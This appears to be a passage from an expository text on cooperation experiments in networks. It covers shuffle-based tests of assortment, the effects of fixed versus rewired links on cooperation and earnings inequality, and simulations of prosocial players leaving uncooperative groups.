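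A correlation of this kind is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Tsvetkova and colleagues shuffled the scores among the players 2,000 times, keeping the network fixed, and measured how far the real correlation was from the shuffled ones. If the real correlation were 0.30 and the shuffled correlations averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the real one would be 3.4 standard deviations above the shuffled average. They treated a correlation more than 1.96 standard deviations from that average as unlikely to be due to chance.

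In two experiments, assortment on fixed networks was above chance in the most tightly clustered networks. In one of these experiments, by Suri and Watts, people therefore came to resemble their neighbours without contributing more. Fixed networks often had lower assortment than networks whose links changed, whether players chose the changes or the experimenters reshuffled partners at random. Players can't seek out cooperators when partners are reshuffled at random, so the higher assortment there can't come from choice of partner.

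The method can also fail in games where players add links freely. If everyone is linked to everyone, every shuffle gives the same correlation, so the method cannot detect assortment however differently people behave. Measuring the final network is also problematic because Wang and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed in the last rounds, just as assortment peaked.

Rewiring affected earnings inequality more consistently. Earnings were more unequal on fixed networks than on randomly reshuffled ones in all seven comparisons, and more unequal than on networks where players chose their partners in 22 of 28, counting results from one further study. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that fixed links let defectors keep exploiting cooperators who can't leave. Either cooperators or defectors could end up the richest on fixed networks.

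In the simulations of *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple*, people with prosocial preferences cooperated more easily the more they were separated from others. But after they left uncooperative groups, the remaining members met fewer prosocial people and had fewer chances to learn to cooperate. The isolation of defecting hubs on fixed networks has a similar drawback.
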